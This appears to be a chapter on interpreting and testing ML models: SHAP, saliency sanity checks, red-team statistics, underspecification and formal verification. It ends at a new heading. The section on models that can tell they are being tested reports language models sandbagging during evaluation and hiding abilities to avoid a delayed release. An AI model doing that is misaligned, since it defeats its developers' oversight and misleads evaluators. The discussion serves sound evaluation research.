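SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the features so that the shares add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The idea is to add the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the prediction, and average those changes over every possible order, as the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains.

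Suppose a model predicts the risk of default using only income and debts. Its average prediction for all applicants is 10%, but it predicts 60% for one applicant. Using only this applicant's income gives a prediction of 30%, and using only their debts gives 20%.

| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Debts, then income | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
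| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 20 |

The shares of 30 and 20 points add up to the 50 points that separate this applicant from the average. However, income alone adds only 20 points and debts alone add 10. The other 20 points arise because this applicant has both a low income and high debts. SHAP splits this interaction equally between the two features, but the result does not show the split. A model with no interaction, in which income always adds 30 points and debts always add 20, would have the same SHAP values. Leaving out the debts would lower the prediction to 30% in the first model and to 40% in the second, so the applicant cannot tell from the SHAP values how much the debts matter.

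With M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are taken into account. In a credit model with 23 features, there are about 4.2 million such sets for each feature, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

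Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing up a prediction has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof assumes that v is already chosen, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice affects the result, so the proof does not show that SHAP is the one correct method.

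The choice matters for questions like the one ProPublica asked about COMPAS. Suppose a model ignores race but uses age, and the two are correlated. Lundberg and Lee define v as the expected prediction given the known features, so race can get a share because it carries information about age. They also suggest treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, in which case race gets nothing. An auditor who reads that "race contributed four points" therefore needs to know which version of SHAP produced the number.

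### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Suppose the ensemble puts an applicant's risk at 24% and the lender refuses everyone above 20%. A search program looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%.

It might find that cutting debts from 45% to 42% of income is enough. To measure distance, the analyst has to decide how many years in the job count as much as 1,000 in income. The analyst should also rule out changes nobody can make, such as erasing a late payment.

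Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered application. If the model gives a risk of 19%, the statement is true of that model. It may stop being true if the lender retrains the model or the applicant's other details change. For example, an applicant who raises their income by changing employer goes back to zero years in the job.

For image classifiers, the simplest saliency maps highlight pixels by their gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other versions are meant to produce cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, guided backpropagation discards negative values as it computes gradients backward through the network, and GradCAM uses the coarse grid in the network's last image-processing layer.

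### Maps that survive when the network is scrambled

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small models that used at most ten words to classify any product review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME found more than 90% of those words. But people mainly need explanations for models they cannot read, and for those models there is no known correct explanation to check LIME's against.

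Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A map that does should change when the network loses its trained weights. The team took a network trained to recognise objects, replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working down from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained.

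The signed values from integrated gradients soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so a picture of a bird produces a bird-shaped map almost regardless of what the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained model.

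Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks had memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, which made the network's answer appear to have a sensible basis.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that features of the task can distort this comparison. On tasks designed to remove the distortion, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. The original experiment therefore may not show that guided backpropagation is always useless, but it does show that a reviewer cannot tell whether a map depends on the network from how convincing it looks. A hospital can repeat the test on its own network before relying on the maps.

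### Models built to look innocent

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that discriminates on realistic cases but switches to a harmless rule when the input looks artificial. The explanations then describe the harmless rule. *LIME* lists this as one reason to be wary of LIME explanations.

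A lender would have to do this deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary explanations are wrong. But it does mean that an innocent-looking explanation from a company with something to hide is weak evidence for a regulator. The regulator could still catch such a model by running it on real applications and comparing its decisions for different groups.

A company can also get the explanation it wants by choosing among explanation methods, without tampering with the model. Krishna and colleagues found, in a study of how practitioners use these methods, that they routinely disagree about which features drove a prediction. They can disagree without being wrong because they measure different things. SHAP compares a loan applicant with the average, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. A lender that has to give the principal reasons for a refusal could therefore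 try several methods and report the reasons it finds least embarrassing.

Even a single method can give different explanations for equally good models. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, applied SHAP to several of the best models for each of five data sets. With fewer than 128 training examples, the explanations varied widely, but they grew more alike as the data increased. As with the curves that disagreed about race and re-arrest, an explanation from a small medical study may describe its model correctly without establishing a fact about patients.

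### What an attribution leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive SHAP value does not imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and that a value of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. People often draw both conclusions from SHAP values.

In a model that uses only debts, the SHAP value of debts is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average prediction. If the applicant's risk is 25% and the average is 10%, the value is 15 percentage points, whether the curve of predicted risk against debts is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's debt level.

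The theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and which treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose someone uses the shares to decide whether a model's prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model of one kind, and the specificity the chance of recognising a model of the other, each for the least favourable model. Then

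sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough that a model can be changed in one place and stay the same elsewhere, as most neural networks can. Someone can leave such a model unchanged near the applicant and adjust it further away until the share takes any chosen value. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

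Because a result about the worst-case model might not apply to the models that training produces, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. They changed one feature by up to a tenth of its range and compared each network's response with the explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both for the direction of the effect and for whether the feature mattered. LIME and plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. This included the plain gradient, even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test of whether a map depends on the network's weights.

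Researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem does not show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any particular rule, but they needed other evidence to be sure.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether more debt would raise an applicant's predicted risk, the lender can run the ensemble at 20 different debt levels and compare the predictions. This takes little computation for one feature, but there are far too many combinations of features to try them all.

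*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a group of correlated features. It also shows that explanations can succeed if they assign shares to groups of features instead of single ones. In the SHAP example, a lender could report that low income and high debts together added 50 points. This would be less detailed than shares of 30 and 20, but it would not suggest that the two effects are separate.

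### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

The most favourable recent evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the explanation alone should be enough to reconstruct the model's predictions.

For partial dependence and ALE, Selbæk and Hammer read the height of each feature's curve for a new case and add the heights to the average prediction. SHAP and LIME produce separate numbers for each case, so the researchers first sort the cases by a feature's value, divide them into 20 groups, and average the numbers within each group to get a curve. They then measure how well the sums match the opaque model's predictions on cases that were not used to build the explanation. An R² score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better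 than always predicting the average.

They did this for 13 real data sets, including medical, chemical and weather data, with four kinds of opaque model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table also shows the results when they shuffled the heights along each curve, and when they let a program stretch or shrink each curve to fit the model better. For data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the last column shows how well the sums ranked the actual outcomes.

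| Method | Match with model | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves | AUC for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

Shuffling made every score much worse, so the measure does depend on what the explanation contains. LIME improved most from rescaling, because its curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat. Selbæk and Hammer also checked that the grouping step was not responsible for SHAP's lead. When they grouped the model's own predictions in the same way, without an explanation, the result was worse than with SHAP.

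Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent of one another, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that uses one curve per feature. In five artificial data sets with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features depend on one another, SHAP won on 12 of the 13 data sets, by 0.096 on average. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that which method does better depends entirely on the dependence between features. The theorem supports them for independent features, but the real data sets also differ from the artificial ones in other ways, so dependence may not be the whole reason for SHAP's lead.

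Selbæk and Hammer say these results "lean the other way" from Rudin's argument. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes and 0.895 for the sums rebuilt from SHAP. So an organisation that keeps the opaque model and explains it with SHAP gets the higher accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions.

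Their evidence shows that SHAP curves are quite informative, but it is weaker against Rudin than they suggest. The opaque models beat the additive model largely because they use interactions between features. Single-feature curves leave these interactions out, so they explain only the part of an opaque model that an additive model could have replaced. On average, the curves also left about a fifth of the variation in the opaque models' predictions unexplained. The additive model in the comparison also lacked terms for pairs of features, which explainable boosting machines include.

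Selbæk and Hammer also say that dependence between features lowers these explanations' scores by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of tabular data. That figure comes from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real data, rescaling raised the score for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. They left out one further data set because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that the result dominated the averages. They disclose this, but the averages therefore don't reflect a failure that a bank could face with its own model.

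The study also tested five existing measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations. Two, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, rated the damaged version as better about two-thirds of the time. A third, called infidelity, usually rated shuffled curves as better than the real ones. A high score for explanation quality in a vendor's report may therefore be meaningless unless the vendor names the measure.

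### Purposes that a partial summary can serve

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of these results. Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that a completely faithful explanation usually has to be the model itself, and ask only that an explanation match the model near the case in question. A summary for a stated purpose doesn't need to be right about everything else. This reply is reasonable, but the explanation then has to be good enough for that purpose.

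The evidence for explaining models after training is strongest in debugging. A developer who sees "Posting" at the top of a list of influential words can remove it, retrain the classifier and test it on other text. A misleading explanation wastes little of the developer's time. Ribeiro and colleagues found that most students who saw explanations of a deliberately bad wolf detector noticed that it relied on snow. But an explanation with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because a model can use a feature whose SHAP value is zero.

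The best explanation for people affected by a decision depends on what they want to know. Wachter and colleagues, as BigInsight (2021) summarises them, argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the model works well for showing people what to change. It can also help someone contest a decision, for example by showing that a mistyped debt figure made the difference. It is less helpful for understanding the decision, because it describes only one way to get a different result. SHAP values are a poor basis for advice about what to change, and a lender should not use them for that without also running the model.

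Reviewers have the most reason to be cautious, because the organisation seeking approval often chooses the method and produces the explanation. They may also accept explanations too easily. Ramachandram and colleagues cite Han and colleagues' finding that experts tend to trust explanations that agree with what they already believe, while laypeople pay more attention to whether an explanation matches the model. A doctor may therefore approve a network because its saliency map highlights the tumour, even though an edge detector might have highlighted it too.

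Partial dependence or SHAP curves can give a reviewer a useful overview of a model's average behaviour, especially if the organisation also reports how well the curves reproduce the model's predictions. If that score were 0.8, the reviewer would know that the curves leave out a good deal, but would need to run the model to find out which applicants they get wrong.

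## The case for judging a model by tests of its behaviour

To find out which applicants the lender's ensemble gets wrong, a reviewer has to run it on loans that have already ended. Some philosophers think the results of such tests should also decide whether to trust a model. In their view, a model needs no explanation if it has proved reliable under the right tests, and it needs those tests even if people can follow how it works.

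### Trusting what works

People rely on many things they do not understand. *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should hold machine learning models to the same standard as drugs. As Grote explains in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London thinks explanations are not a safe guide because doctors know too little about causes, so the best evidence is a randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and compare how the two groups fared. A trial is a stricter test than a good score on a test set. A model might find more tumours without helping anyone live longer, if the extra tumours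 would never have caused harm.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues more generally that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. A lender worried about discrimination can compare the ensemble's decisions for men and women without knowing how it reached them. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, reports Krishnan's further point that tracing how a network produced an answer does not justify the answer, just as listing which of a person's neurons fired does not give their reasons.

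The comparison with neurons works for a large network but not a points score, because a rule such as "three points for debts above 40% of income" is both a step in the calculation and a reason an applicant can dispute. Krishnan also does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### What counts as a good record

Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, develops computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, list four safeguards that the theory relies on: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge. They object that the last two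 assume a field that already agrees on how to use such models, whereas people disagree about how much judges should rely on risk scores.

Durán does not think a high test score is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs. Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing someone is a criminal because of their face, however well the network scores. A test compares outputs with labels, so it cannot show that the labels measure what people think they measure.

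Durán adds that looking inside the network would not help, because the functions that produced an output cannot also justify it. This goes too far, since a reviewer who learned that the network relied on the curve of people's mouths would have a good reason to reject it.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a case in which testing seems to be enough. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. A research team trained an opaque network on the volunteers' answers. The network picked out 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nearly a third of these went unconfirmed, but this did little harm because experts could look at each one. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method in a familiar domain if its training data are varied, its users keep track of possible biases, and it has done well against established results. In a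 new domain, they also want independent methods to give the same answer.

A lender is in a worse position than the astronomers because it may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Its test data therefore come only from people whom an earlier model or loan officer accepted.

Recht agrees with Breiman that an analyst who wants predictions should use whatever predicts best, but rejects the idea that accurate forecasts show that the forecaster understands the world. Understanding requires experiments, in which people change something and rule out explanations. This is a reason to check a model by deliberately altering its inputs as well as scoring it on past cases.

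### Do trial results carry over?

Grote's main reply to London is that a drug trial is better evidence of what will happen at other hospitals than a trial of a model is. Researchers often claim that a drug's average effect will hold elsewhere if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff there use a different camera or label their data differently. In Thailand, poor lighting at a hospital made many photographs of patients' eyes unusable for a model that had outperformed eye specialists during its development.

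Grote admits that philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials carry over, so the difference may be one of degree. The Thai case partly supports London's argument, because the problem appeared when staff used the model in a real clinic. But it also shows that one successful trial would not justify using a model everywhere. Grote adds that a doctor cannot tell from a model's average accuracy when to overrule it for a particular patient.

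### Kinds of test

A model's score on a held-out test set estimates how often the model will be right on new cases from the same source. To learn more, researchers use stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially chosen inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

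Stratified tests break the results down by group. The lender's ensemble might be wrong about 14% of all applicants but 30% of those under 25. Shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in some known way, such as photographs with added noise or patients from another hospital. Contrastive tests change one thing about a case and compare the outputs. The lender could submit the same application twice, with one more late payment the second time, and check that the estimated risk does not fall.

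A model that outputs probabilities also needs a test of calibration, which checks whether those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The lender can take all the test loans that the ensemble gave a 20% to 30% risk of default. If about a quarter of them defaulted, the ensemble is well calibrated in this range. If 40% did, the lender is taking more risk than it thinks, even if the ensemble ranks applicants perfectly.

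CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, organises tests by ability, such as understanding negation. Suppose a program labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Testers can give it simple sentences with an obvious answer, such as "The food was not good." They can change a detail that should make no difference, such as the waiter's name. They can also add a sentence that should make the review more negative, such as "I will never come back", and check that the program's score moves in that direction. Templates let testers produce thousands of such sentences with little effort.

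Other methods search for failures. In an adversarial search, a program repeatedly alters an input and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. The result can be a photograph that looks unchanged to people but that the model mislabels. In red teaming, people or programs try to get a model to do something harmful, such as explain how to make a weapon, and adapt each attempt to the last response. These searches can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but they do not measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

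### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model passes all of about 3,000 sampled tests, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at that confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the reviewer would need about three million tests without a failure. No number of sampled tests can lower it to zero, though for some models a proof can cover every input.

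*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to sets of prompts for testing language models, such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The table shows how likely a model is to answer all 520 safely at various true rates of harmful answers, and how many prompts a tester would need to reduce the chance that every answer is safe to 5%.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce it to 5% |
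|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight prompt collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that such tests work well for common kinds of harm but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer whose model answers all 520 test prompts safely can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%. Reporting only that testers observed no harmful answers may lead people to assume the model is safer than the test shows.

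A reviewer can also calculate how much a clean result should change their mind. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. After n safe answers, the new odds of the higher rate are

old odds × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If the higher rate has a 50% probability before testing, 520 safe answers reduce that probability to 7% when p is 1 in 100, but only to about 44% when p is 1 in 1,000.

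Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur estimates that the chance with AdvBench is about 23%.

Demanding a perfect result has its own cost. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 0.1% and the model's true rate is 0.05%. The model is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A tester can instead allow some failures and estimate the rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of tests this takes as

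n ≥ (z/d)² × p,

where p is the expected failure rate, d is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p and d both at 0.0005, n is about 7,700. Even this is rough, because the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when the tester expects only about four failures.

### When 3,000 tests count as fewer

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

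1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts are worth about 880. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

Kaur finds a related problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. From this, a reader can estimate with 95% confidence that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts sometimes lead to harm. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the reader cannot work out the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

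In red teaming, a tester who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. One trial can still be strong evidence if the team is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

of what they were. If the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attack reduces the odds only to two-thirds. A high success rate on its own therefore does not show that a team's verdict is worth much. Kaur recommends measuring the team's success rate on a model that is known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report the rate.

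### Making the test resemble the use

A bound on the failure rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose that the lender tests its ensemble on 900 salaried applicants and 100 self-employed ones, and that it is wrong about 1% of the first group and 10% of the second (the numbers are invented). The overall error rate is 1.9%. If 40% of next year's applicants are self-employed, the lender should expect

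0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends this kind of reweighting. Reweighting requires a forecast of who will apply, and it cannot correct for a group that nobody thought to test.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. This makes them a poor sample of ordinary use, but they could still be a good sample of attacks, since the people who wrote them meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing tests.

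### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A small test can help predict rare failures in wider use. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test. They then use the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger collection.

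Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume, with some support from the mathematics of extreme values, that −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n, so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that Q is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts (again, the numbers are invented). Then −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds, and the same factor gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

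The team tested the method on prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024 such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the risk of the riskiest single prompt, 72% of the forecasts across all the models and sample sizes they tried were that close, and about a third were too low.

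This early warning lets a developer fix a problem before anyone has seen it happen. But a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, and the method assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, so it gives no warning about a new kind of attack.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

If the test data share a flaw with the training data, even a very large test will miss it. One such flaw is target leakage, in which an input reveals the answer in the records but will not be available or meaningful in use. If the lender's records include the number of calls from its debt collectors, a model can use that number to predict default almost perfectly, but new applicants have had no such calls. D'Amour and colleagues cite a finding by Winkler and colleagues that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the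 marks around growths they already considered cancerous, so using the ink improves the model's score on a random test set from the same photographs.

The network that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018 picked up on the word "portable" in hospital X-rays, and on subtler signs of where and how staff had taken the image. An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the test score. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from another where 2% do. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives every patient there the same risk, has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined data but does no better than guessing within either hospital.

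DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that many networks that accurately detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, as Grote recounts. Testing at a new hospital can reveal such a fault, but only if the misleading clue is absent there or is linked to the disease in a different way.

A test on data from another source may also show that a model fails but not why. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. Because the network was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell whether it had learned something peculiar to the first program.

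### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the skin cancer example, a model scores best on the available data by using the ink, so training will tend to produce models that use it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. Some of the equally accurate models in a Rashomon set rely on sensible features and others on accidental ones, and ordinary training does not favour the sensible ones. The two kinds may behave differently on unfamiliar data.

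D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only details such as the random starting weights. They did this for photographs, medical images, text and health records. In each field, models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data performed differently on stress tests. If the stress-test data had simply been harder, all the copies should have got worse by about the same amount.

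Suppose the lender trains 50 copies of its small network, and all of them have an AUC between 0.79 and 0.80 on ordinary test loans (these numbers are invented too). On applicants from a new region, their AUCs might range from 0.62 to 0.76. A lender that trained only one copy would not know where in this range its copy fell. Stress test results also apply only to the copy tested, so a lender that retrains the network every three months has to repeat the tests each time, even if the data and the program have hardly changed.

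Because of underspecification, the lender can also use stress tests to pick the best of the 50 copies without losing accuracy on ordinary loans, then confirm the result on fresh data. D'Amour and colleagues likewise suggest that requiring sensible behaviour need not make a model less accurate. But developers have to know which behaviour to require. A lender that never thinks to test the copies on applicants from a new region will not learn that they differ there.

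### Models that can tell they are being tested

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in use. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated. A model might, for example, hide an ability that would lead its developer to delay release.

Adding more prompts of the same kind does not solve this problem. If a model recognises the test and behaves cautiously throughout, its 100,000th safe answer adds little to what the first few showed. A result from a red team also becomes weaker. Take the team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose that a new unsafe model would recognise half of the team's campaigns and behave well in those. The team's chance of success against it falls to 45%, and a failed attack now reduces the odds that the model is unsafe only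 to

(1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.61

of what they were, instead of 1/9. The team would not know this if it had measured its success rate on a model that did not recognise tests.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret. This stops developers from training a model on the answers, but the model may still recognise a secret prompt as a test by its style. Prompts taken from real use are harder to recognise as tests. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, but by then the model may already have caused harm.

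Testing agents, which are models that can run programs and use websites, poses an additional danger because their actions can affect systems outside the test, whereas a credit model only produces numbers. If testers ask an agent to break into an imitation of a company's network and leave a route to the internet open, it may break into a real network. Testers can reduce this risk by cutting off outside access, limiting what the agent can do and watching it while it works. However, isolating the imitation can make the result less informative, because the agent may more easily recognise it as a test.

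## The case for proving properties of a model

Testing can miss failures because a model may detect the test and behave well only until it ends, or because the model may fail on an input nobody tried. Formal verification avoids both problems because it does not rely on a sample of the model's behaviour. A program called a verifier uses the model's weights to work out what the model could do on every input in a stated region. If it proves that the model meets the specification on all of them, the proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones. The proof still holds if next year's applicants differ from this year's, provided they fall within the region.

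A verifier takes a specification, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the model's outputs must meet for every input in that region. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or "unknown". A verifier is sound if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and complete if it always returns one or the other given enough time. A reviewer sometimes wastes time using an incomplete verifier, but may approve a faulty model by relying on an unsound one.

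### Bounding a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation passes whole ranges through the network instead of single values. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. y could equal 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, which cannot happen because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

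Branch and bound, which CORELS uses to search rule lists, deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately:

| Range of x₂ | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every input falls in one of the two halves, so the claim is proved. Proving a stricter claim takes more parts. Quarters give a bound of 1.25 and eighths give 1.125, so repeated halving must reach eight parts to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

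A verifier can also split on the hidden units, each of which is either on (positive) or off (zero). If both are on, y = 2x₁ − 1. If only one is on, y is x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂ − 1, and if both are off, y is 0. None of these can exceed 1, so checking these four cases proves that y is at most 1. No finite number of cuts to the input ranges would have shown this. But the number of cases can double with each unit, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

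Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Many current tools bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed range. In the example, h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2. When the tool adds these, x₂ cancels and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5. This proves the original claim without splitting.

### Collision warnings for unmanned aircraft

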